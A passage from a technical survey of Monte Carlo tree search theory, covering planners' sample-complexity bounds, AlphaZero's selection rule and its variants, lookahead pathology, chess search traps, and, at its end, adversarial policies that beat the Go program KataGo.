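Loose steps in the proof account for some of the simulations that BRUE's bound requires. Feldman and Domshlak also analysed an idealized planner that chooses all its actions at random and uses each simulation to update every policy consistent with it. Its bound starts to apply much sooner, after about (K²B)^H × 4(H/d)² ln K simulations, where d is now the smallest gap between policies. But this planner has to keep a separate average for every policy, which is possible only for the shortest horizons. In their experiments on sailing problems and random game trees, BRUE compared well with UCT long before its bound applied.

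### Smoothing the maximum

Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2019), in *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games*, avoid κ and the gaps altogether. Their planner, SmoothCruiser, estimates the value of the current state in a modified problem, where the agent also receives a reward for choosing its actions at random. The modification replaces the maximum over K action values with

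F(Q) = λ ln Σₐ exp( Q(a)/λ )

which exceeds the maximum by at most λ ln K. For the corridor's two values in the first room, 0.4 and 0.656, and λ = 0.1, F is 0.664.

SmoothCruiser avoids the non-polynomial cost of sparse sampling by exploiting the fact that a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances:

1. Estimate all action values roughly, with an error of order √ε. This takes only about 1/ε samples.
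2. Approximate F near these estimates by a linear function. Since the error of this approximation is quadratic in the error of the estimates, it is of order ε.
3. The slopes of F are positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over actions. Draw one action from it, simulate that action once, and continue from the next state to correct the rough estimate.

In the example, the distribution gives "go" a probability of 0.93. The third step needs only one sample. The first step calls the procedure again, but with a tolerance of order √ε, then ε^(1/4), and so on. The number of calls is at most of order

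1/ε × 1/ε^(1/2) × 1/ε^(1/4) × … = 1/ε²

The last step averages about 1/ε² such estimates, which brings the total to 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent doesn't depend on γ. At γ = 0.9 it is smaller than the 6.6 in the sparse sampling lower bound, which is possible because SmoothCruiser estimates a different quantity.

The constants are again enormous. The linear approximation is accurate enough only below a tolerance of (1 − √γ)λ/K, so SmoothCruiser uses sparse sampling above it. For γ = 0.9, λ = 0.1 and K = 2 actions, the threshold is 0.0026, and the paper's formulas give more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰ calls for the sparse sampling part alone. Grill and colleagues describe the planner as impractical in most situations.

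*Second-Order Smooth Planning with Optimal-Transport Bellman Smoothing* (Dam, 2026) reduces the exponent from 4 to 3 by adding a quadratic term to the approximation. The remaining error is cubic, so the rough estimates can have an error as large as ε^(1/3), which takes about ε^(−2/3) samples. The same recursion requires a total of 1/ε calls instead of 1/ε². The final average brings the total to 1/ε³, so halving the tolerance multiplies the number of calls by 8 instead of 16.

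Computing the quadratic term directly would require accurate values for all actions, but Dam shows that the term is proportional to a variance, which the planner can estimate by drawing two random actions and simulating each twice. The method also lets the user specify which actions are similar. If the user does not, the smoothing reduces to SmoothCruiser's, and the exponent is still 3. Dam presents this as a result about the number of simulator calls and does not claim that the method is fast on large problems.

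### Does solving the smoothed problem solve the original one?

Over a whole run, smoothing can raise the value of a state by up to λ ln K/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, λ = 0.1 and K = 2 actions, this is 0.69. The error can change which action looks best, because smoothing raises values more in states where many actions are about equally good.

Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.5 at every step as long as the agent picks the right one of two actions, while the wrong action ends the run with no reward. Another state gives 0.45 at every step whatever the agent does. Their true values are 5 and 4.5. In the smoothed problem with λ = 0.1, the first value hardly changes and the second rises to 5.19. An agent that compares the smoothed values therefore picks the second state and loses a tenth of its reward, however accurately it has planned.

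A smaller λ reduces this error but also removes the advantage of smoothing. To guarantee that smoothing shifts the value by at most ε, λ must be at most ε(1 − γ)/ln K. SmoothCruiser's threshold for using the linear approximation is then below ε, and for two actions and γ = 0.9 it is less than 0.4% of ε. SmoothCruiser's tolerances start at ε and grow as it recurses, so they never fall to the threshold, and it runs sparse sampling throughout. Grill and colleagues note that their method returns to the non-polynomial sample complexity of sparse sampling as λ goes to 0. Dam's constants also grow as the smoothing weakens, and Dam explicitly doesn't claim the 1/ε³ rate for the original problem.

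The rates of 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε³ therefore apply to agents whose behaviour is meant to be partly random, as many reinforcement learning methods assume. Both papers state that no polynomial worst-case bound is known for the ordinary maximum. That was true in 2019, but the multilevel method of Beck and colleagues has provided one since 2023, with an exponent that depends on γ.

### Testing a value against a threshold

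Sometimes a planner only has to decide whether a position's value reaches a threshold. Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search*. They consider a fixed tree in which the agent and an opponent alternate moves, so the value of each internal node is either the maximum or the minimum of its children's values. Each leaf gives random rewards with an unknown mean. The planner must decide whether the root's value is at least θ and be right with probability at least 1 − δ.

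For very small δ, no method can use fewer than about ln(1/δ)/D samples on average, where D follows from a simple recursion. If the correct answer is yes:

- at a leaf whose mean is at least θ, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its mean and θ;
- at a maximum, D is the largest D among the children, since one good child is enough;
- at a minimum, 1/D is the sum of 1/D over the children, since all of them must pass.

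A node whose value is below θ has a D of 0. For example, suppose θ is 0.5 and the agent has two moves, each with two possible replies. The success rates are 0.8 and 0.7 after the first move, and 0.9 and 0.4 after the second. The second move's value is the lower of its two rates, 0.4, so its D is 0. For the first move, 1/D is 5.2 + 12.2 ≈ 17.3, so reaching an error rate of 1% takes about 80 samples. About 70% of them should go to the leaf with a rate of 0.7, because it is harder to distinguish from 0.5.

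The planner doesn't know these proportions, so it estimates them from its samples and keeps drawing from the leaf that has fallen furthest behind its target. As δ goes to 0, the number of samples matches the lower bound, including the constant. Nameki and colleagues found that measuring the shortfall as a ratio instead of a difference cut the number of samples severalfold. At ordinary values of δ, the planner needs more samples than the lower bound because its stopping rule must allow for errors at every leaf. The result also assumes the tree is given, so it does not cover the error from cutting the search off at the leaves.

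### The methods compared

None of these planners needs κ or the gaps as input, but a user who doesn't know them usually can't predict how large a budget will be enough.

| Method | Setting | What the bound limits | Simulator calls for error ε | Are κ or the gaps needed to predict the cost? | Run at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPD | Deterministic | Simple regret | (1/ε)^(log κ/log(1/γ)), or log(1/ε) if κ = 1 | κ | Robust version in a driving simulator |
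| Scale-free planning | Deterministic transitions | Simple regret | As OPD without noise, as OLOP with noise | κ | Numerical experiments |
| OLOP, KL-OLOP | Random outcomes, fixed action sequences | Expected simple regret against the best sequence | (1/ε)^max(2, log κ/log(1/γ)) | κ | Numerical experiments |
| StOP | Random outcomes | Simple regret, with probability 1 − δ | (1/ε)^(2 + log κ/log(1/γ)) | κ | No, exponential running time |
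| TrailBlazer | Random outcomes | Error in the state's value, with probability 1 − δ | (1/ε)^max(2, log(Bκ)/log(1/γ)) | κ | No, too many recursive calls |
| MDP-GapE | Random outcomes, H steps | Simple regret, with probability 1 − δ | Σₐ H²(BK)^(H−1)B/max(Δₐ, Δ, ε)² | Gaps | Numerical experiments |
| BRUE | Random outcomes, H steps | Expected simple regret | Proportional to log(1/ε) after a very long start | Gap d and probability p | Sailing grids up to 40 × 40 |
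| SmoothCruiser | Smoothed problem | Error in the smoothed value, with probability 1 − δ | 1/ε⁴ | No | No, impractical |
| Second-order method | Smoothed problem | Error in the smoothed value, with probability 1 − δ | 1/ε³ | No | No such claim |
| Thresholding search | Fixed tree with random leaves | Probability of a wrong answer | ln(1/δ)/D, with no ε | Distances of the leaves from θ | Experiments on fixed trees |

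(Constants and logarithmic factors omitted. The definition of κ differs between methods.)

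## Search guided by a learned prior: PUCB and AlphaZero's rule

The planners described so far start with no information about which actions are good. A 19 × 19 Go board has 362 possible moves, so 800 simulations allow only about two per move. Programs for such games therefore use a predictor to estimate, before the search starts, how likely each move is to be the best. The search can then concentrate on plausible moves, but it also has to correct the predictor's mistakes.

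### PUCB and its regret bound

Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, treats this as a bandit problem with K arms. The predictor gives each arm i a positive weight Mᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Rosin's algorithm PUCB ("predictor + UCB") then plays the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √( 3 ln t / (2s) ) − (2/Mᵢ) √( ln t / t )

where t is the number of the current play and s is how often PUCB has already played the arm. An untried arm counts as having an average of 1 and no confidence term. On the very first play, the penalty is simply 2/Mᵢ.

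The first two terms are almost the same as in UCB1. The third is a penalty for arms the predictor considers unlikely. After 100 plays, it is 0.86 for an arm with weight 0.5 and 43 for an arm with weight 0.01, while rewards range from 0 to 1. The penalty shrinks as t grows, so a low weight delays an arm without excluding it forever.

Let M∗ be the weight of the best arm. Rosin proves that the expected cumulative regret after n plays is at most

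(17/M∗) √(n ln n)

The number of arms, K, doesn't appear in this bound. UCB1's worst-case regret is of order √(Kn ln n), so, ignoring constants, PUCB has the better bound if M∗ is above 1/√K, which is 5.3% for 362 moves.

The proof first bounds the number of arms PUCB tries in n plays. If an arm's weight is below M∗/(1.61√n), its penalty keeps its score below the best arm's throughout. Since the weights sum to 1, at most 1.61√n/M∗ arms can reach that threshold. With 800 plays and M∗ = 0.5, PUCB tries at most 91 arms, even if there are thousands.

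The next part follows the analysis of UCB1. PUCB returns to an inferior arm only when an average reward is unusually far from its expected value or when that arm has had too few plays. For any given number of plays, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality limits the probability of such a deviation to t⁻³, so these deviations add only a constant number of plays for each arm that PUCB tries.

The regret from arms with too few plays depends on their weights. At most 2/M∗ arms have more than half the weight of the best arm, and together they add at most about 11√(n ln n)/M∗ to the regret. Every other arm has a penalty at least twice as large as the best arm's, which acts like a wider gap between their rewards. Each of these arms adds at most 3Mᵢ√(n ln n), and because the weights sum to 1, together they add at most 3√(n ln n). Summing all the contributions to the regret gives the constant 17.

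Regret can never exceed n, so the bound says something only when it is below n.

| Weight on the best arm | Plays before the bound falls below n | The same if the constant were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10,700 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 371,000 | 650 |
| 0.01 | 51 million | 117,000 |

Even with a perfect predictor, the bound gives no information at 800 plays. Rosin notes that the constant is loose because the proof uses rough estimates for simplicity. A better constant would help a lot when the predictor is good. But if the best arm has a weight of only 0.01, even a constant of 1 would leave the bound uninformative at ordinary budgets.

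Rosin also considers how to turn a predictor's probabilities into weights. If Pᵢ is exactly the probability that arm i is the best, the expected bound is proportional to the sum of Pᵢ/Mᵢ over all arms. Using the probabilities as weights makes every term 1, so the sum is K, the same as with equal weights. The rare cases in which the best arm has a tiny weight cancel the gain from the cases in which the predictor is right. Weights proportional to √Pᵢ minimize the sum. If one of 362 moves has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, these weights reduce the sum from 362 to 48.

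### AlphaZero's rule

AlphaZero's predictor is a neural network. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, explain that the network estimates the value of each new position, which replaces the rollout, and gives each move a prior probability P. At every node, the search takes the action with the highest value of

Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the action's average value so far, n is its number of visits, N is the total for all actions at the node, and c is a constant. This rule is known as PUCT. After the search, AlphaZero chooses a move based on the visit counts and trains the network to predict those counts, so that later searches start with a better prior.

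| | PUCB | AlphaZero's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the prior | Subtracts a penalty that fades over time | Multiplies the exploration bonus |
| Growth of the bonus while other actions are played | √(ln t) | √N |
| Decline of the bonus with the action's own plays | 1/√s | 1/(1 + n) |
| Value of an untried action | 1 | Usually 0 |
| Rewards | Independent draws around a fixed mean | Values from a search that keeps changing |

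DeepMind presented AlphaZero's rule as a variant of PUCB. But Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, points out that nobody has published a complete proof of the connection and that researchers generally assume the rule came from experiments.

Part of Rosin's proof also applies to AlphaZero's rule. Suppose untried actions have a value of 0 and at least one tried action averages 0.5 or more. The search then simulates an untried action only when cP√N is above 0.5. With c = 1 and N = 800, this requires a prior P of at least 1.8%, so the search tries at most about 57 actions.

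The argument about unusual averages fails, even for an ordinary bandit with fixed means. If the best arm has received a fraction f of all N plays, its bonus is about cP/(f√N). The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality then bounds the probability that its average is too low by more than this bonus by

exp( −2c²P²/f )

With c = 1, P = 0.5 and f close to 1, this is 0.61 however large N becomes. In PUCB, the corresponding probability falls as t⁻³, so these failures add only a constant in total. The inequality doesn't apply in this form inside a tree, because the values there drift.

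This doesn't show that the rule performs badly. If the best arm's score drops below another arm's, its bonus still grows with √N and eventually brings the search back to it. The analysis would be simple if each arm's reward were fixed. Once the search had tried the best arm, it would return to an arm with prior P and gap Δ only while that arm had fewer than cP√N/Δ plays. Since the priors add up to 1, all later plays of inferior arms would add at most c√N to the total regret.

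Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, illustrate the rule with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1. One pays +1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. With equal priors, the rule never stops selecting the worse machine, but that machine's share of N plays shrinks as 1/√N. With c = 1, it gets about 33 of 800 plays.

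### Good actions with a small prior

Suppose that in the corridor's first room, the network gives "go" a prior of 1% and "stop" the other 99%. Stopping yields 0.4, and going on has a true value of 0.656. Under AlphaZero's rule with c = 1, the search first tries "go" after about 1,800 simulations. With a budget of 800, the search never tries "go", so the agent stops.

PUCB with the same weights would first try "go" after about 1.6 million plays. In this example, AlphaZero's rule corrects the predictor much sooner, even though only PUCB has a proven guarantee.

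A single visit may not be enough, because the network may also underestimate the second room. If visits to "go" return 0.3 on average, the hundredth visit comes only after about a million simulations. The number of simulations grows with the square of the number of visits, and this growth compounds across the levels of a tree to produce the doubly exponential times on the D-chain.

To guard against poor predictions, Rosin replaces each weight Mᵢ with (2/3)Mᵢ + 1/(3K), so that no weight falls below a third of the average. This worsens the main bound by a factor of at most 1.5. With these weights, regret grows only logarithmically after an initial period if all the gaps are large enough. But with 20 arms and gaps of 0.1, the theorem's condition requires that period to last about 2 billion plays.

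During training, AlphaZero also mixes random noise into the priors at the root. As Trudeau and Bowling describe, it replaces the prior p with (1 − ε)p + εd, where d is drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The noise leads the search to try different moves in different games, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum prior for any particular move, and it doesn't change the priors deeper in the tree.

### Visit counts as the solution of an optimization problem

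A justification for AlphaZero's rule came several years after the rule itself. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, define the visit share of an action as (1 + n)/(|A| + N), where |A| is the number of actions. They then consider the distribution y over actions that maximizes

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(P, y), where λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

The first term is the average value under y. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P, y) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/y(a)). The solution is

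y(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where the number α makes the probabilities add up to 1. Frankston and Howard give a simple interpretation of this formula: apart from the "1 +" in the denominator, it is the distribution of visits that would make the indices of all actions equal.

For the first room of the corridor, with the correct values 0.4 and 0.656, equal priors and c = 1, the solution gives "go" a probability of 83% at N = 80, 94% at N = 800 and 99.3% at N = 80,000. The weight λ rises until N equals the number of actions and then falls roughly as 1/√N, so the prior loses influence as the budget grows. (A later section considers whether this penalty could make an agent safer.)

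Grill, Altché and colleagues prove two facts about the connection. First, AlphaZero's rule always picks the action for which one more visit would increase the objective fastest, with λ held fixed. Second, the visit share of that action is never above its probability in the exact solution, so each visit goes to an action that has had too few or exactly enough. If the solution stayed constant during the search, the two distributions would differ for any action by at most

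(|A| − 1) / (|A| + N)

With 800 simulations, this is about 0.1 percentage points for two actions and 31 percentage points for 362 actions. But the solution changes as the search continues, because the Q values change and λ depends on N.

More importantly, these results describe how the search responds to its own value estimates, whether or not they are correct. In the example where "go" has a prior of 1%, its estimated value is still 0 after 800 simulations. With that estimate, the exact solution gives "go" a probability of 0.08%, and the search gives it 0.12% of the visits. The visit counts closely match the solution, but the agent makes the wrong choice. With the true value of "go", the solution would give it a probability of 86%. Proving a regret bound would require showing that the estimates become accurate in time, which the optimization argument doesn't address.

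The result did suggest a better algorithm. With few simulations, visit counts can only roughly approximate the solution because they are whole numbers. Grill, Altché and colleagues therefore calculated the solution exactly and used it to guide the search, choose actions and train the network. They tested this version against MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the new version scored much higher with 5 simulations per step, and the two scored similarly from about 24 onwards.

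### Improving on the prior with few simulations

A more modest guarantee is possible for very small budgets. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) ask only that the search be at least as good as its prior. If the prior assigns probability π(a) to each action a, and q(a) is that action's value, the selected action should have an expected value of at least Σ π(a) q(a).

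Even this can fail to improve on the prior. In their example, three actions have values of 0, 0 and 1, and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling from the prior yields 0.2 on average. A search that uses its only two simulations on the two most probable actions never tries the third, so it yields 0. AlphaZero doesn't guarantee an improvement either, because the noise added at the root can make an already optimal prior worse.

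Their method, Gumbel AlphaZero, works as follows when there are n simulations and each one reveals an action's exact value:

1. Add an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each action's prior.
2. Simulate the n actions with the highest sums.
3. Add an increasing function σ(q) of the observed value to each of these sums, and choose the action with the highest total.

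With Gumbel noise, the action with the highest sum in step 1 is a random draw from the prior. That action is always among the n candidates, and because it starts with the highest sum, step 3 can replace it only with an action of higher value. The final choice is therefore at least as good as the draw from the prior whatever the random numbers are, so this also holds on average. In the example above, with two simulations and a steep σ, the expected value rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

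The proof requires correct values for the simulated actions, but in an actual search, a single simulation returns the network's estimate for the next position. Suppose the prior in the corridor's first room is 90% for "go", but the network values "go" at 0.35 instead of the correct 0.656. Following the prior gives an expected reward of 0.63. With two simulations and the σ that Danihelka and colleagues use in Go, the agent chooses "go" only 41% of the time, and its expected reward falls to 0.51. Trudeau and Bowling likewise state that AlphaZero's search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough.

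With larger budgets, Gumbel AlphaZero can visit actions several times to reduce noise in their estimated values. It allocates these visits with Sequential Halving, a bandit method designed to minimize simple regret. With 200 simulations and 16 candidate actions, it runs four phases of about 50 simulations, splits each phase's simulations equally among the remaining actions, and drops the worse half of the actions after each phase. The improvement guarantee assumes exact values, so it doesn't carry over to these noisy averages.

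On a 9 × 9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. On the full board with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded MuZero. These experiments measure how well the network learns from many weak searches. They don't show that two simulations are enough to play well, because the agents on the small board used 800 simulations per move in evaluation.

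### Taking variance into account

AlphaZero's bonus is the same for an action with steady results as for one with erratic results, although steady results need fewer samples. Weichart's rule PUCT-V uses the standard deviation σ̂ of the values observed for each action:

Q + c₁ P σ̂ √N/(1 + n) + c₂ P ln N/(1 + n)

with c₁ = √2 and c₂ = 3. Weichart starts from UCB-V, a bandit rule whose bonus depends on the observed variance, and works out which optimization problem its visit counts approximately solve. Adding a prior to that problem gives a new selection rule. One version, UCT-V-P, follows this derivation strictly, and PUCT-V also adopts the faster-growing bonus of AlphaZero's rule. Like the earlier optimization argument, the derivation doesn't provide a regret bound for tree search.

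In Weichart's tests on two-armed bandits and artificial trees, both rules had lower cumulative regret than the corresponding rules without variance. Weichart also trained networks on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 64 simulations per move. PUCT-V did better than AlphaZero's rule on the two games with random elements, Asterix and Seaquest, and about as well on the deterministic ones. The extra calculations had no measurable effect on running time.

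The formula works poorly when a good outcome lies behind many identical poor ones. If all results of an action have been the same, σ̂ is 0 and only the logarithmic term remains. Suppose an action with a prior of 10% has returned exactly 0.3 on each of 100 visits, and another action averages 0.5. AlphaZero's rule with c = 1 tries the first action again after about 40,000 simulations, but PUCT-V does so only after about 10²⁹. The artificial trees in Weichart's experiments have rewards throughout, so they don't test for this problem.

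### Faster search with a fixed allocation

Frankston and Howard also use the exact solution of the optimization problem, but to speed up the search. AlphaZero's search needs the result of one simulation to choose the path of the next, so it evaluates positions one at a time. Their method, RMCTS, divides the simulations in advance. Each node uses one simulation for itself and distributes the rest among its actions in proportion to the prior, so the network can evaluate all positions at the same depth together. RMCTS then works back from the leaves to the root, calculating the exact solution at each node and using it to average the values below.

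For a single Othello position with 2,048 simulations, RMCTS took 14 milliseconds and AlphaZero's search took 790 milliseconds. RMCTS plays somewhat worse when both use the same number of simulations. In 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations per move for each side, it lost by an average of 4 discs. With 512 simulations per move against AlphaZero's 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and used less than a tenth of the time. Frankston and Howard also report that networks trained with RMCTS reached the same quality in about a third of the training time.

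They attribute the weaker play at equal budgets to the fixed allocation, which can't send more simulations to a move that turns out well. But it also ensures that a move with poor early results still gets its share. An action with a prior of 1% gets 7 or 8 of 800 simulations, whereas AlphaZero's rule may give it none. In the D-chain with 30 rooms and equal priors, half of the remaining simulations continue at each level, so about 2 billion are enough to reach the goal. That is far too many for practical use, but it is close to what exhaustive search needs and many orders of magnitude fewer than AlphaZero's rule needs.

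### Current use

AlphaZero's rule is still the usual choice in systems that combine tree search with a learned prior, and Weichart calls it the de facto standard. But not all recent planners use it. For example, Agent-UCT, a method for language models, builds on UCT, whose bonus contains no prior.

The rule is also unsuitable when two opponents move at the same time, because the best strategy may then be random, as in rock paper scissors. Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, study such games, including a pursuit problem and a contest over tracking a satellite. At each node they use regret matching, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to how much better each would have done so far. For a single decision with fixed payoffs, the average regret after T rounds is at most

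(range of payoffs) × √(number of actions) / √T

With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, this is 0.05 after 800 rounds.

Becker and Sunberg also prove a bound for a search that starts from learned estimates. The planner treats these estimates as if they came from earlier rounds, and their errors add to the regret in proportion to those rounds' share of the total. Suppose the estimates count for 200 rounds and the planner then runs 800 more. If the errors add up to 0.01, the bound falls from 0.05 without a prior to about 0.047. If they add up to 0.1, it rises to about 0.065, so a poor prior gives a weaker guarantee than no prior. The effect of the errors fades with more rounds. Like the bound without a prior, this one covers a single decision. For the whole search tree, the convergence guarantee is only asymptotic.

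## Errors in learned evaluations and the evidence from games

A search that stops before the end of a game needs an estimate of the outcome. AlphaZero's network returns the same estimate every time it evaluates a given position. More simulations average out random noise, but they can correct a network's error only by searching past the position where it occurs.

### How a leaf error reaches the root

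Suppose the network's value for every position at the bottom of the tree is within ε₀ of the true value. Taking a maximum over actions or an average over outcomes can't increase the largest error, and discounting multiplies it by γ at each level. After H levels, the error is at most γ^H ε₀, which is the first term in the convergence theorem of Shah and colleagues. As in sparse sampling, the chosen action can be worse than the best one by up to twice this error, or 2γ^H ε₀. With ε₀ = 0.2 and ten levels, this bound is 0.14 for γ = 0.9 and 0.36 for γ = 0.99.

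Programs for board games normally count a win the same however long it takes, so γ is 1 and the bound doesn't shrink with search depth. Deeper search then helps only if the network is more accurate on the deeper positions or the search reaches the end of the game.

The bound also depends on the largest error at any leaf in the tree. Training reduces a network's average error on its training positions, but even when that average is small, the error at some leaves can be very large.

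### Why taking the maximum favours overestimates

Errors that average to zero can still mislead a planner. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.55 or enter a branch with ten actions, each worth 0.5. The network's estimate of each action's value is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability. A planner that uses the highest estimate as the branch's value will value it at 0.6 unless all ten estimates are too low, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. It therefore enters the branch almost every time and loses 0.05 in reward. If the branch had only one action, the planner would make this mistake half the time.

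The effect grows with the size of the search. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of ten estimates is too high by 0.15 on average, the highest of 100 by 0.25, and the highest of 1,000 by 0.32. At the opponent's moves, the search takes the minimum, which favours underestimates in the same way.

Averaging reduces this bias. In the first example, the average of the ten estimates exceeds 0.55 only 5.5% of the time. But UCT returns more often to actions with high estimates, which moves its average towards the maximum. Averaging also fails when the errors aren't independent. If the network overrates a whole type of position, the estimate for every leaf in the branch may be too high by the same amount.

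### When deeper search makes worse decisions

In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions, a phenomenon called lookahead pathology. Minimax search examines all moves to a fixed depth, assuming each side chooses its best option. In the games they studied, each final position is a win or a loss independently of its neighbours.

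A short calculation shows how errors can grow in such a game. Suppose that every position has two moves and that the player to move can win 61.8% of positions, the proportion that stays constant from level to level. Suppose also that the evaluation is wrong about 1% of positions. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions the opponent can win, so the search is wrong about a lost position if it is wrong about either of the two that follow. This roughly doubles the error rate. A won position often has only one winning move, so a single error can be enough there too. Together, these effects increase the error rate by about half every two levels, to about 7.5% after ten levels. Deeper search therefore helps in this game only if the evaluation's own error rate falls by more than a third for every two levels of depth.

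Chess programs generally benefit from deeper search. Nau and others concluded in 2010 that pathology is worst when there are many moves per position, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation has only a few distinct values (recounted in Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022, *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*). These conditions are mostly absent from real games, although some subgames of chess and variants of the board game Kalah do show pathology.

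Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether the same thing happens to UCT. In their model, each position has b moves and is a win for one side or the other. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. Otherwise, one randomly chosen move preserves the win, and each of the others gives it up with probability g, which they call the critical rate. At g = 0 no move is a mistake, and at g = 1 every position that the player to move can win has exactly one correct move. The rules are the same for both players, so the good outcomes aren't confined to one part of the tree as they are in the D-chain.

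They prove that for g = 1, UCT with a large enough exploration constant c shows pathology even if every evaluation is correct. UCT then builds its tree almost level by level and averages the results. If each position has two moves, the agent wins all the positions just below the right move and half of those just below the wrong one. This difference halves with each further level, and ten levels below the two moves it is 0.1 percentage points. The averages become so similar that chance can decide which move UCT chooses. Under the theorem's conditions, a search of a few nodes always chooses correctly, while a large search does no better than a coin flip.

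For general g and b, each level multiplies the difference by 1 − g(1 − 1/b). With g = 0.5 and two moves, about 5.6 percentage points remain after ten levels, so low critical rates do much less harm.

The theorem requires c to be at least √(N³/(2 ln N)) for N simulations. For a search of 100 simulations, c must be at least about 330, whereas UCB1 uses 1.4. The experiments are more relevant to normal use. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games of depth 50 for each setting and gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 iterations. They drew the evaluations at random from the scores that Stockfish, a strong chess program, assigns without search to won and lost positions.

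At g = 1, UCT's accuracy fell below its level at ten iterations in every setting tested, whatever the exploration constant or number of moves per position. At g = 0.9, this happened mainly when both were high, and at g = 0.5 the decline almost disappeared. The paper plots the decline separately for each setting and gives no overall figure for its size.

Coquelin and Munos enlarged UCT's exploration bonus to stop it from neglecting a good branch for too long, but in these games extra exploration can obscure a distinction that a small search makes correctly. This is consistent with UCT's convergence on a fixed tree, because accuracy can fall as the budget grows through any practical range and recover much later.

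Whether this happens in real games is an open question. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates for about 20,000 chess positions in each of several samples, using deep Stockfish searches to approximate the true values. In about 40–50% of the positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the outcome. Later in the game, most rates were close to either 0 or 1, so a chess game passes through both dangerous and harmless regions. They recommend plotting decision quality against the number of simulations before deploying UCT.

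### Traps in chess

Chess also gives direct evidence about search traps, a type of position that sampling handles badly. In 2010, Ramanujan, Bart Selman and Ashish Sabharwal defined a search trap as a position that a player enters by a wrong move and from which the opponent can force a win within k moves. They found many in chess, even in games between grandmasters. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) extends the idea to soft traps, where the opponent gains a specified advantage instead of a certain win.

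They looked for soft traps in 50 complete grandmaster games by comparing minimax searches of depth 2 and depth 8. In 52% of the games, the two searches disagreed significantly at least once about the value of the best move. This is the share of games, not positions, so it doesn't show how often a player faces a trap. It also depends on the evaluation function and on what counts as a significant disagreement.

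The results of the matches between UCT and minimax depended heavily on the chess knowledge built into the programs. In the matches without any chess knowledge, both methods evaluated unfinished positions by random play, and both examined about the same number of positions. Counting a draw as half a win, UCT scored 74% against minimax of depth 2, 94% against depth 4 and 96% against depth 6.

With the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess, the ranking reversed. UCT with this function needed only 100 iterations to score 85.5% against UCT with random playouts and 10,000 iterations. But even with 50,000 iterations, it was only about as strong as a depth-2 minimax search using the same function. A poor evaluation can't explain this result, so Ramanujan and colleagues attribute it largely to the structure of chess.

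UCT has trouble with traps because it scores a move by averaging the results of its simulations. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies to a move, and one wins while the other 29 lose. After one visit to each reply, the agent's average score for the move is 97%, although the move's true value is 0. UCT soon corrects this if the winning reply ends the game at once. But if the opponent needs several precise moves in a row, UCT must find each of them while the averages still favour the agent.

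Ramanujan and colleagues measured this in binary trees of depth 20, where the right first move led to a forced win and the wrong one led to a trap that looked better at first. When the win was shallow and the trap was deep, UCT took about 560 iterations to settle on the win if its first samples favoured the right move, and about 3,800 if they favoured the trap. When both were deep, it took 30,000 or more whichever move the first samples favoured. They also calculated how long early mistakes persist. A node that has averaged 0 over 1,000 visits needs another 2,333 visits that all return 1 before its average reaches 0.7.

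Go was UCT's great success at the time, and its search space seemed to suit sampling better than that of chess. A Go position has so many moves that minimax can't search deeply, and nobody had a good evaluation function for it, but random play to the end gave useful information. Checkmate can also end a chess game at any point, whereas a Go game is scored on the whole board at the end. Ramanujan and colleagues mention this difference but don't test its effect. Later attacks on Go programs show that Go has traps too, at least for programs that rely on a learned evaluation.

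### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that combines AlphaZero-style training with tree search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo, in order to find positions it handles badly. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It couldn't read the weights of KataGo's network, but it could query the network on any position, and it used these queries during its search to predict KataGo's replies.

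The first attack made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played from its network without search. The attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 simulations per move.

A second attack kept working when KataGo searched much more. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Training this adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Using 600 simulations per move, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used 1 million simulations per move, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million. Running 10 million simulations takes more than an hour per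 move on high-end consumer hardware.

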